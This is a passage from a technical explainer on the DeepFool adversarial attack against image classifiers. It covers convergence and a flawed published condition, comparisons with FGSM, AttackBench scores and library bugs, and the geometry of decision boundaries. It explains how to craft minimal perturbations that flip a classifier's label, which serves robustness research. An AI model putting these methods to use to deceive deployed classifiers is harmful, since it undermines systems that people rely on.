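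For a ReLU network, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no β exists for a region that includes such a point. Once a run is close enough to the boundary within one linear piece, it reaches the boundary in one more step, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a run will get that close. In practice, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that runs take fewer than three iterations. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), which presents a variant that finds smaller perturbations, reports that DeepFool typically needs fewer than four on state-of-the-art image classifiers.

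The iteration can converge to a boundary point that is not the nearest one to the input. The step length, |f|/‖∇f‖₂, is zero everywhere on the boundary, so the iteration can stop at any boundary point it reaches. At the nearest point on a smooth boundary, the total perturbation is also perpendicular to the boundary. The derivation does not guarantee this, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say that their own convergence result doesn't either.

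### A published condition that does not work

That result is Proposition 1 in *SuperDeepFool*. It assumes that a ball of radius ε around x₀ contains a boundary point, that the gradient is β-Lipschitz, and that its length is at least ζ in the ball. According to the proposition, the DeepFool steps converge to a point on the boundary if ε < (ζ/β)². In the appendix, *SuperDeepFool* first derives sₙ₊₁ ≤ (β²ε/ζ²)sₙ, which would make the steps shrink under this condition, but then states that the assumptions give βε/ζ² < 1, which is a different condition.

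Neither condition can be right, because both depend on units that have no effect on the attack. Measuring pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies ε by 255 but (ζ/β)² by 255², so a change of units can be enough to satisfy the stated condition. The condition in the proof depends on the scale of the logits, because multiplying f by a large number makes βε/ζ² as small as desired and leaves every step unchanged. The condition s₀ < 2ζ/β compares two lengths, so neither change affects whether it holds.

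The score f(x) = arctan(x/1000), starting from x = 2,000, is a counterexample to the proposition. The boundary is at zero, so a ball of radius 2,100 around the starting point contains it. Within the ball the gradient is at least 0.000056, β is about 0.00000065, and (ζ/β)² is about 7,470, which is more than 2,100. Yet repeated steps lead to −3,536, then to 13,951, and then still further from the boundary on alternate sides. The actual attack would stop at −3,536 because the sign has changed, but it would have moved 5,536 to cross a boundary 2,000 away. The condition derived above excludes this case because it requires the first step to be shorter than about 173.

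The mistake seems to come from using β for two purposes. The proof's inequality follows if β limits how fast both f and its gradient change, but the proposition assumes only the limit on how fast the gradient changes. The squared inequality for the step lengths still holds, so the proposition can be repaired by replacing its condition with one on the first step.

### Gradients per iteration

With ten classes, each iteration needs one forward pass and ten backward passes. Backpropagating each difference fₖ − f₁ directly would reduce the ten to nine. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a full iteration needs 1,000 backward passes, and the network is usually much larger.

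The authors' code has the same default limit of ten classes as CleverHans and Foolbox. It sorts the logits once, at the original image, and keeps the predicted class and the nine classes with the next-highest logits throughout the run. The original experiments took between 50 milliseconds and 1.1 seconds per image, depending on the network and hardware.

A short list can leave out a low-ranked class with a steep gradient. If the list is also fixed at the start, it can leave out a class that becomes a close competitor only after the image has moved. In both cases the attack steps towards a face that is further away than necessary. It may still end on a class outside the list, because the label test covers all the logits. Some implementations consider every class instead. For example, thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool*, from the ARES attack library, sets the number of classes to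 the number of logits.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted an average of 14 gradient computations per image for DeepFool on a CIFAR-10 network and 23 on an ImageNet network. If each iteration computes ten gradients, these averages equal 1.4 and 2.3 iterations, which fits the reports that DeepFool needs very few iterations. The average was 34 gradient computations on an ImageNet network trained on adversarial examples and 43 on an MNIST network trained to resist perturbations.

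### How a run can fail

DeepFool does not always change the label. In the same experiments, its fooling rate (the share of images whose label it changed) was 100% on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, 99.1% on a normally trained ImageNet network, 98.2% on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and 93.4% on the resistant MNIST network.

Small gradients can make DeepFool's steps too long. If a class's score trails the current class's score by 2 and the gradient of the difference has length 0.01, the step towards that class has length 200. Two 32 by 32 colour images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most 55.4 apart, so this step ends outside the set of valid images, and the linearisation is unlikely to be accurate at that distance. The algorithm doesn't limit the step length. If the gradients of all the differences are exactly zero, there is no direction to follow and the formula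 divides by zero.

A run can also cycle between faces. Consider a network with one input value x and three logits:

f₁ = 0, f₂ = −1 − max(0, −x), f₃ = −1 − max(0, x) + 3 max(0, x − 3).

The label is class 1 for every x below 5, where class 3 overtakes it. Suppose the attack starts at x = 1. Class 2 has zero gradient there, so its face is infinitely far away. Class 3 trails by 2, and the gap would shrink if x decreased, so the attack moves to x = −1. There, class 3 has zero gradient and class 2 trails by 2, with a gap that would shrink if x increased. The attack therefore returns to x = 1 and repeats the two steps indefinitely. The overshoot doesn't break the cycle, because with the paper's code the points settle near 1.04 and −1.04.

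Implementations stop such runs by capping the number of iterations, by default at 50 in the authors' Python code and 100 in their MATLAB code. The Python function returns the accumulated perturbation even if the label has not changed. After 50 steps of the cycle above, this perturbation has a length of about 0.04, while the true distance to the boundary is 4. Anyone who averaged the lengths without checking the labels would count this failure as an extremely fragile image. The function also returns the original and final labels, so the check is easy.

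Implementations differ in how they handle images that the classifier already gets wrong. The original algorithm starts from the predicted label, correct or not, and looks for a perturbation that changes it. The ARES version compares the prediction with the true label and returns the image unchanged if they differ. Including these images in an average distance would therefore add positive values with the original algorithm and zeros with the ARES version.

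The last difficulty is keeping pixels within the valid range. The Python loop doesn't do this, while CleverHans lets the user set limits for clipping. Clipping can undo part of a step. Suppose an image has pixel values (0.9, 0.5), and a linear score with gradient (3, 4) has to rise by 1. The projection gives (1.02, 0.66), which clipping changes to (1, 0.66). The score then rises by only 0.94, so even this linear classifier needs further steps. If the clipping happens inside the loop, those steps approach the valid optimum at (1, 0.675). If it happens only at the end, the original label may come back. If every pixel the step would change is already at its limit, clipping removes the whole step, and the attack repeats the same step until it reaches the iteration cap.

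The demonstration script in the official DeepFool code subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.225 before it calls DeepFool. The perturbation lengths DeepFool returns are therefore about 4.4 times as large as they would be for pixel values between 0 and 1, and it would be wrong to clip these inputs to that range.

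## Cost and perturbation size compared with single-step gradient attacks

With its usual settings, DeepFool computes ten gradients per iteration, whereas the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient in total. The extra computation is worthwhile if it makes the perturbation much smaller. Published comparisons disagree about how much smaller it is, partly because they choose the FGSM step size differently.

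### How FGSM follows from a linearised loss

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the training loss J, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Near an image x, the loss is approximately

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x)·r.

They looked for the perturbation that raises this expression the most while changing no pixel value by more than ε. Each pixel value has its own term in the dot product, so every one should move by the full ε, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative:

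r = ε sign(∇J(x)).

The linearised loss then rises by ε‖∇J(x)‖₁. If the image has n pixel values and the gradient components have an average magnitude of m, this rise equals εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels.

The formula is exact for logistic regression, which has two labels and an affine score, because the loss depends only on the score and no other perturbation within the limit moves the score further in the harmful direction. A logistic regression classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the images wrong after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. For neural networks the formula is an approximation, but the same ε still produced an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST for a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. A convolutional maxout network reached 87.15% on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.1.

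Under an ℓ₂ limit, the same argument gives the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes a step of length ε along the gradient itself, r = ε∇J(x)/‖∇J(x)‖₂. Either step needs one forward and one backward pass, however many classes there are.

### The first step of each attack

In the ℓ∞ norm, DeepFool's first step towards class l is

r = (|gₗ(x)| / ‖∇gₗ(x)‖₁) sign(∇gₗ(x)).

DeepFool's ℓ∞ step, like the fast gradient sign method's, is a sign vector multiplied by a number. DeepFool takes the signs from the gradient of a logit difference instead of the gradient of the loss, and it computes the step's length from the image instead of using a preset ε.

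With two classes, the signs are the same. If g is the other class's logit minus the current class's, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + eᵍ), and its gradient is a positive multiple of ∇g. DeepFool's first step is therefore an FGSM step with ε = |g|/‖∇g‖₁. For the two-pixel classifier from the first section, this ε is 0.357. An FGSM step with ε = 0.25 leaves the label unchanged, and one with ε = 0.5 changes it but is 40% larger than necessary.

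With more classes, the signs can differ, because the loss gradient gives each rival class a weight equal to its probability. Take the three-class example again, but let the gradient for class 3 be (−3, 4) instead of (3, 4). Class 2 trails by 2 and has a probability of 0.119, while class 3 trails by 5 and has a probability of 0.006. The loss gradient is about

0.119 × (1, 0) + 0.006 × (−3, 4) ≈ (0.10, 0.02),

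so FGSM raises both pixels. Class 2 catches up only when ε reaches 2, and class 3 would need ε = 5. DeepFool lowers the first pixel and raises the second, which brings class 3 level after a change of 5/7 ≈ 0.71 to each. Even with the best possible ε, the FGSM perturbation is 2.8 times as long as the DeepFool one, because the probabilities give most of the weight to the runner-up.

Increasing the loss also does not guarantee that the predicted label changes, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out. With ten classes and cross-entropy loss, the prediction is always wrong once the loss exceeds log 10 ≈ 2.30, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1. The prediction is always right while the loss is below log 2 ≈ 0.69. Between these values, it depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

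### The 2015 measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the penalised L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues on six networks. For each image, they divided the ℓ₂ length of the perturbation by the ℓ₂ length of the image, and averaged this ratio over the test set (the validation set for ImageNet). The reported running times are for generating one adversarial example.

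| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Penalised method | FGSM size ÷ DeepFool size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 110 ms | 1.0 in 20 ms | 0.25 in over 4 s | 5.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 in 50 ms | 0.39 in 10 ms | 0.12 in over 2 s | 3.5 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1,100 ms | 0.12 in 180 ms | 0.024 in over 50 s | 5.2 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 in 220 ms | 0.13 in 50 ms | 0.039 in over 7 s | 4.3 |
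| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 in 510 ms | 0.035 in 50 ms | – | 13 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 in 800 ms | 0.047 in 80 ms | – | 25 |

DeepFool's perturbations were about 3.5 to 25 times smaller than FGSM's, but took roughly 4 to 10 times as long to compute. The penalised method's perturbations were 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's and took more than 30 times as long to compute. The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a laptop, so only times in the same row are comparable.

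On GoogLeNet, an average change of about one 500th of the image's own length was enough to alter the label. (The paper's text describes the ImageNet perturbations as 1,000 times smaller than the image, which is a loose rounding of its own figures.)

The paper also compares perturbation sizes in the ℓ∞ norm for the four smaller networks, measuring each as the largest change to any pixel divided by the image's largest pixel value. DeepFool used its ℓ∞ step for this comparison.

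| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | FGSM ÷ DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

DeepFool still found smaller perturbations on every network, but the gap narrowed to between 1.9 and 3 times.

### How fair the comparison was

Part of the larger ℓ₂ gap comes from scoring an ℓ∞ method in a norm it was not designed for. To close a gap m in a logit difference with gradient w, a sign step over n pixel values needs an ℓ₂ length of √n m/‖w‖₁, whereas the shortest ℓ₂ step has length m/‖w‖₂. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, calculated the average ratio between the two for a hyperplane with a random orientation. In high dimensions, the shortest step is √(2/π)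 ≈ 0.80 times as long as the sign step, which makes the sign step about 25% too long. (Their theorem describes this as the ratio of the ℓ₂ distance to the ℓ∞ distance. The proof actually measures the sign step by its ℓ₂ length, and the ratio in the theorem's wording would be √n times larger.)

The sign step is too long by a larger factor when the gradient is concentrated in few pixels, because it changes the unimportant pixels as much as the important ones. If a tenth of the pixel values had equally large gradients and the rest had tiny ones, the step would be about √10 ≈ 3.2 times too long. For the networks with results in both tables, dividing the ℓ₂ gap by the ℓ∞ gap gives a rough estimate of the factor due to the choice of norm, which is between 1.3 and 2.3. The two ImageNet networks have the largest gaps, but this factor can't be estimated for them because they have no ℓ∞ results.

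The other problem with FGSM is choosing its step size, ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues knew of no general rule for this, so for each network they used the smallest ε at which 90% of the data were misclassified. FGSM used that ε for every image, regardless of its distance from the boundary, whereas DeepFool computed a separate length for each image.

Using the same ε for every image makes FGSM's perturbations look too large even if their direction is perfect. If FGSM always moved straight toward the nearest boundary point, and the distances to the boundary were spread evenly between 0 and 1, changing 90% of the labels would require an ε of 0.9, while the average distance would be 0.5. FGSM's perturbations would therefore appear 1.8 times too large. If the distances followed an exponential distribution, the factor would be 2.3. These factors are close to the measured ℓ∞ gaps of 1.9 to 3,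 so the shared ε may account for most of them. The paper does not report the distribution of distances needed to check this.

The comparison favours FGSM in one respect, because its average perturbation size includes the images on which it failed. Each failure counts as a perturbation of size ε, although a successful one would have to be larger or point in another direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM could not change every label even with a very large ε. FGSM moves each image along a straight line set by a single gradient, and the label may stay the same along the whole line.

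The comparison does show that FGSM with a single step size can give misleading measurements of robustness. After the Network in Network classifier was retrained on FGSM examples, FGSM exaggerated the improvement and missed the loss of robustness in the first epoch that DeepFool measured. But testing whether DeepFool's extra gradients lead to a better direction requires searching for a separate FGSM ε for each image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes such a search, but notes that it only shortens the perturbation along the original sign vector.

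### How AttackBench measures attacks

Cinà and colleagues included DeepFool in AttackBench, a benchmark of 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. Most implementations run with their default settings. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark tests the attacks on five networks, one undefended and four with different defences.

AttackBench places a wrapper around each network that counts forward and backward passes separately for each image. An attack may use 2,000 passes in total. After that, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps running but makes no progress. The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful perturbation found during the run, because some implementations return their last result even when an earlier one was better.

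The score uses the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. A better attack brings the curve down sooner and leaves less area under it. Let ρ be the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and let A be the area under the attack's curve. Let A* be the area for a hypothetical best attack, which for each image uses the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. Both areas extend up to ε₀, the size at which the best attack's robust accuracy reaches zero. Then

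score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

The score is 100% if the attack matches the best result on every image and 0% if it finds nothing within ε₀.

Suppose the smallest known distances for three correctly classified images are 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so that ε₀ = 1. An attack whose perturbations are always 50% too long finds 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. It scores (0.7 + 0.1 + 0)/(0.8 + 0.4 + 0), or 67%. If the third distance were 10, the same attack would score 98%. The score can rank attacks on one network, but a single image with a large distance can change it a lot, and it can't be converted into a ratio of perturbation lengths.

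For FGSM and other fixed-budget attacks, the search for the smallest successful ε starts at 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 1 in the ℓ₂ norm. It doubles ε after each failure and halves it after each success until it has found both a failing and a successful value, then narrows the interval between them by binary search. The paper says the search has ten steps, but the recorded counts for FGSM are about 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image. Almost all of those backward passes are redundant because the gradient at the original image does not depend on ε, so a program written for this search would need only one backward pass per image and some forward passes.

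### Why the single step scored higher

Averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM scored 62.9 in the ℓ∞ norm and Foolbox's DeepFool scored 46.8. In the ℓ₂ norm, the single-step gradient attack scored 37.9, while DeepFool scored 40.6 in Foolbox and 32.3 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). These figures come from a table of the worst-performing attacks, where each row gives the result of the weakest implementation it covers. The results for each network, listed in the appendix, show a different pattern.

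| Network | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | FGSM, ℓ∞ | DeepFool, ℓ₂ | FGM, ℓ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.0 | 56.2 | 67.2 | 44.3 |
| Certified defence | 79.5 | 84.1 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 27.0 | 62.1 | 27.1 | 25.6 |
| Gradient obfuscation | 0.9 | 51.8 | 0.9 | 37.8 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 59.7 | 60.3 | 50.0 | 36.0 |
| Average | 46.8 | 62.9 | 40.6 | 37.9 |

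The DeepFool columns are for Foolbox, and the FGM column is for CleverHans, the weakest of four nearly identical implementations.

DeepFool did better on the undefended network in both norms. This is consistent with the 2015 experiment, where DeepFool also found smaller perturbations on undefended networks. In the ℓ₂ norm, DeepFool also did better on three of the four defended networks, though only slightly on one of them.

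The network with gradient obfuscation has a large effect on the averages. Its defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, so the network's output can jump as the input changes. Gradients are then a poor guide to the distance to the boundary. DeepFool's score was close to zero, although the Foolbox version changed every label in the ℓ₂ norm, so its perturbations must have been far larger than necessary. This would not have been visible from the fooling rate alone, which was 100%. The original and AdvLib implementations of FAB, which uses the same hyperplanes as DeepFool, scored no higher than 1.4 on this network.

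This problem affects FGSM less because it uses only the signs of the gradient and finds the step length by trial. DeepFool computes the length from the gradient's magnitude and has no later search to correct a step that was too long. This difference may also explain why FGSM led by 35 points in the ℓ∞ norm on the third network in the table, but the benchmark does not separate errors of length from errors of direction.

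If the network with gradient obfuscation were excluded, the ℓ∞ averages would be 65.7 for FGSM and 58.3 for DeepFool, so FGSM would still lead, but by less than half as much. In the ℓ₂ norm, DeepFool would lead by 50.5 to 37.9. AttackBench shows that a single direction with a well-chosen length can compete with DeepFool in the ℓ∞ norm, particularly on defended networks. This supports the suspicion that the shared ε caused much of the gap in the 2015 experiment. Neither attack is a reliable measure of robustness, since the best iterative attacks in the benchmark averaged above 90 in both norms.

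### Passes, running times and faulty code

The search also removes most of FGSM's advantage in cost. These are the average counts on the undefended network:

| Implementation | Norm | Forward passes | Backward passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Foolbox | ℓ∞ | 40 | 20 | 56.2 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | ℓ∞ | 48 | 47 | 67.0 |
| FGM, CleverHans | ℓ₂ | 41 | 20 | 44.3 |
| DeepFool, original code | ℓ₂ | 4 | 24 | 67.2 |
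| DeepFool, Foolbox | ℓ₂ | 81 | 80 | 67.2 |
| DeepFool, ART | ℓ₂ | 334 | 1,666 | 47.9 |

The original DeepFool code needed fewer passes in total than the single gradient step with its search, and scored 23 points higher. Foolbox's version reached the same score with nearly six times as many passes, perhaps because it processes images in batches and continues until the last image in a batch has a new label. It still ran faster than the original code, taking 21.2 seconds against 32.9. Running times vary just as much for identical calculations. Five libraries' versions of FGSM had the same ℓ∞ score and nearly the same pass counts on this network, but one took 7.8 seconds and the other four took 30 to 32.

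The ART version of DeepFool used all 2,000 passes it was allowed and still left 22% of the labels unchanged. Anyone who tested only this version would have concluded that DeepFool was slow, unreliable and barely better than a single-step attack. The ℓ∞ results include only Foolbox's implementation of DeepFool, so we can't tell whether another would have done better.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. The TorchAttacks version of DeepFool crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes, because the code then looks for a class that doesn't exist. Two other attacks crash under particular conditions. Different default settings can matter as much as errors. ART's version of APGD, an iterative fixed-budget attack, restarts five times instead of once. In the ℓ₁ norm, it used up its passes before trying smaller budgets and scored about 26, compared with 90.9 for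 the original code.

On the undefended network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its 5.2% success rate appears to come entirely from images the network already misclassified. The benchmark's formula should give it a score of 0, but the appendix lists 66.2 in the ℓ₂ norm, only one point below DeepFool. The scores are therefore wrong for at least some runs that fail on many images, which makes the score for ART's DeepFool doubtful too. The comparison between FGSM and Foolbox's DeepFool is more reliable, because on this network FGSM changed 99.8% of the labels in the ℓ∞ norm and Foolbox's DeepFool changed 100%.

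### Where a single step is still the better choice

Some tasks need many adversarial examples but do not need the smallest perturbations. In adversarial training, the network learns from altered images that must be recomputed as its weights change, so each additional gradient slows training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with more than twenty methods and tested the results with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Training with multi-step PGD and averaged weights took 7,027 seconds and gave a robust accuracy of 50.5%. LIET, an improved single-step method, reached 50.0% in 2,605 seconds. Plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds but reached only 37.3%.

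The improved methods are necessary because of a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes how a network's robustness to multi-step attacks can suddenly fall to 0% within a few epochs of single-step training, while its robustness to FGSM rises rapidly. The network has learned to resist little besides that particular step, so FGSM is a poor test for a network trained on FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that such training lowered a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this figure alone does not show that the network was robust to stronger attacks.

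Burfitt and colleagues use FGSM to measure the size of the decision boundary. They sample random points from a region of the input space and estimate the share that lie within a small distance ε of the boundary. For small enough ε, this share is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface volume, so it indicates how intricate the boundary is. They use 100,000 points for each measurement and repeat it on ten networks for every training setting. They only need to check whether each point's label changes within ε, so FGSM's preset step length suits the task. The distances are between 0.0003 and 0.003 in the main experiments, small enough that the linearisation should introduce little error.

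They accept that FGSM will miss some points near the boundary, so the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. They found a more serious problem in networks they had trained well past the best test loss. Far from the boundary, many of the computed loss gradients were exactly zero, which gives FGSM no direction, so they advise using another attack in those regions. Some of these zeros may come from the rounding problem described earlier, which affects the loss gradient but not the logit differences that DeepFool uses.

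## Why the boundary point found is often not the nearest one

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so the perturbation it returns may be longer than necessary. It may go well past the decision boundary, or it may lead to a part of the boundary that is not the nearest. A line search along the perturbation can shorten it to end at the boundary, but cannot correct a wrong direction.

### Two conditions that the shortest perturbation meets

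The shortest ℓ₂ perturbation r ends on the decision boundary and is perpendicular to the boundary at that point. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues check DeepFool's results against these two properties.

Both conditions are necessary wherever the boundary is smooth. If r ended beyond the boundary, the straight path from the image x to x + r would have crossed it earlier, and stopping there would give a shorter perturbation. If r met the boundary at a slant, it would have a component along the boundary, and sliding the endpoint back along the boundary by a small distance h would shorten r by an amount proportional to h. The boundary's curvature changes the length only in proportion to h², so for small enough h the new perturbation is shorter.

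The gradient of the logit difference is perpendicular to the boundary, so we can test the second condition by checking whether the cosine of the angle between r and this gradient at the endpoint is 1.

There are two exceptions. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. The nearest point may lie on a crease that juts towards the image, where there is no single perpendicular direction. Limits on pixel values can also prevent the shortest valid perturbation from being perpendicular. In the earlier clipping example, the shortest valid change was (0.1, 0.175), which is not parallel to the gradient (3, 4).

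### Excess length and wrong direction in one example

Suppose an image has two values, u and v, and keeps its label inside the ellipse u²/4 + v² = 1. The score g = u²/4 + v² − 1 is negative inside the ellipse and positive outside, and its gradient is (u/2, 2v).

At the starting point (0.5, 0.5), the score is −0.6875 and the gradient is (0.25, 1), which has length 1.031. DeepFool's first step has length 0.6875/1.031 = 0.667 and ends at (0.662, 1.147), where the score is 0.425, so the label has changed and the attack stops. A line search back along the step finds the boundary at (0.613, 0.952), which is 0.466 from the start. The nearest boundary point, (0.568, 0.959), is slightly closer, at a distance of 0.464.

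DeepFool's perturbation is 0.203 too long. The line search removes 0.201 of this, and the wrong direction accounts for the other 0.002. The step is too long because the gradient grows from 1.03 at the start to 1.93 at the boundary, so the score rises faster than the linearisation predicts. The direction is off by only 5 degrees at the boundary, which adds little length because, for a flat boundary, a path at an angle α to the shortest one is 1/cos α times as long.

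The same ellipse gives very different results from other starting points. The table leaves out the 2% overshoot.

| Start | DeepFool | After line search | True minimum | Cosine at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.667 | 0.466 | 0.464 | 0.996 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 2.897 | 1.045 | 0.859 | 0.885 |
| (0.1, 0) | 19.95 | 1.900 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

From (0.5, 0.1), the perturbation is still 22% too long after the line search. From (0.1, 0), the gradient is tiny and points along the ellipse's long axis. The line search shortens the step from 19.95 to 1.9 and ends at (2, 0), the tip of the ellipse. This perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, but it is nearly twice as long as necessary because the boundary is much closer in the upward direction.

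A point can therefore meet the two conditions without being the nearest. Even from (0.5, 0.5), four points on the ellipse meet both, at distances of 0.46, 1.45, 1.62 and 2.56. The last is the furthest point on the ellipse from the start.

### Measurements on image classifiers

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested the first condition on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 network. They multiplied each DeepFool perturbation by factors between 0 and 1 and recorded the fooling rate. The rate fell sharply near 0.9, so about a tenth of the length was typically unnecessary. If the perturbations had ended on the boundary, the rate would have fallen sharply as soon as the factor dropped below 1. The usual overshoot of 1.02 could explain a fall near 0.98, but not one near 0.9.

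*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) had already noted that DeepFool's solutions are usually not on the boundary. That attack starts from DeepFool's result and first runs a binary search between it and the original image. (If the segment crosses the boundary several times, a binary search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest.)

To test the second condition, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint on three CIFAR-10 networks. The average was 0.89 for LeNet, a small early convolutional network, but 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for the larger WRN-28-10. On ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10, DeepFool's perturbations were closer to parallel to the boundary than perpendicular to it.

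These cosines do not measure how much longer than necessary DeepFool's perturbations are. If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.21 would mean that the perturbation was 4.8 times as long as necessary, but the best attacks in the same paper found perturbations roughly half as long as DeepFool's on WRN-28-10. One reason for the mismatch may be that the cosines are measured at the endpoint, which is often past the boundary, where the gradient may already have turned. The paper also plots cosines after a line search moves the perturbations back to the boundary. These are not concentrated near 1 either, so the perturbations do point in the wrong direction, even if this adds less length than the average cosines suggest.

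They also ran the line search on four CIFAR-10 networks, one with standard training and three with adversarial training. The known excess in the last column of the table is DeepFool's perturbation size minus the size that a corrected version of the attack achieved.

| Network | DeepFool | After line search | Reduction | Share of known excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WRN-28-10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 16% | 30% |
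| Defended network 1 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 15% | 52% |
| Defended network 2 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 19% | 40% |
| Defended network 3 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 17% | 72% |

The line search shortened the perturbations by similar proportions on all four networks, but the share of the excess that it removed varied widely. On the standard network, most of the excess remained, and only a better direction could have removed it. On the third defended network, most of the excess came from DeepFool going too far past the boundary. The shares are approximate, especially for the standard network, because the published sizes have only two decimals. The paper also reports a DeepFool perturbation size of 0.26 for a standard WRN-28-10 in another experiment and does not explain the difference.

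### Switching between faces

With several classes, DeepFool may step towards one face of the local polyhedron and then towards another. Each step is perpendicular to its target face, but the sum of the steps need not be perpendicular to the boundary where the run ends.

This happened in the earlier three-class example with a curved logit difference, where the run reached the boundary at (2, 0.8) although (2, 0) would have been enough. Before the overshoot, this perturbation ends exactly on the boundary, so a line search cannot shorten it. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal there, (1, 0), is 0.93, and the perturbation is 8% longer than necessary.

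Switching probably doesn't explain most of the wrong directions on WRN-28-10. If the average run took about 1.4 iterations, as estimated earlier, at least 60% of the runs took a single step and could not switch. Any wrong direction in those runs arose because the gradient at the original image pointed the wrong way, or because the face that looked nearest from that image was not actually the nearest.

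### Boundary curvature

The boundary's curvature can rule out some of the false solutions that meet both conditions. It also affects how much a wrong direction lengthens the perturbation.

Where a perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, the boundary may bend towards the image on both sides, as the ellipse does. If it bends more tightly than the sphere centred on the image that passes through the same point, neighbouring boundary points lie inside the sphere and are therefore closer to the image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) note in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that the boundary can bend towards the image at its closest point only if its radius of curvature there is larger than the point's distance from the image.

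The radius of curvature at the tip of the ellipse is 0.5, so the perturbation of length 1.9 that ended there fails this test, although it passed the other two. For the start at (0.5, 0.5), the test also rejects the points at distances 1.62 and 2.56. It does not reject the point at distance 1.45, because that point is closer than its neighbours on the ellipse. No purely local test can show that a nearer point exists on the other side.

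If the boundary instead bends away from the image, a perturbation in the wrong direction must be larger to reach it than if the boundary were flat. Several studies found that boundaries tend to bend this way, which they call negative curvature. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reported it for boundaries near natural images. Mickisch and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that the boundary is flat in most directions and curved in only a few.

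Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at boundary points around 50 images, using ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced the ReLU units with smooth ones so that second derivatives existed. Every point had directions of both positive and negative curvature, but the average curvature tended to be negative for the normally trained network. Curvature was much stronger in the directions that led to nearby boundary points than in random directions. An attack therefore moves in the directions where a flat model is least accurate, so the flat cross-sections along random directions are only limited evidence that such a model is accurate along the attack's path.

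The same study also found a reason why missing the nearest point may matter less than expected. For each of 100 images, the study searched for a short perturbation, then for another at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 perpendicular directions. A perturbation of length 0.25 lowered the normally trained network's accuracy from 95% to 2% in the first direction and to 10% in the tenth. Most images therefore had short adversarial perturbations in at least ten perpendicular directions, so an attack that misses the shortest may still find one of similar length.

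Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured the curvature of the loss in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* and showed that adversarial training makes networks more linear near the data. This should help DeepFool, but adversarial training also moves the boundary further away, so each linearisation has to hold over a longer distance.

Figures from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give a rough idea of how these effects combine. They divided the largest second derivative in any direction by the length of the gradient. Multiplying this ratio by the distance to the boundary estimates how much the gradient could change on the way, relative to its own length. The ratio averaged 74 on a standard CIFAR-10 network and 1.7 on an adversarially trained one. But the typical distance was about 0.1 on standard networks and 1.0 on the adversarially trained one, so the product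 fell only from about 7 to 1.7. This is a worst-case estimate, since curvature is much lower in most directions, but it may help explain why DeepFool still left a substantial excess on the defended networks.

### A provable bound near the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, asked when a gradient gives a distance with a provable error bound. They studied a simpler procedure than DeepFool. With two classes, it computes the gradient once, at the original image, and follows that straight line to the first boundary crossing, at distance t. If d is the true distance to the boundary, they proved that

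d ≤ t ≤ ρd

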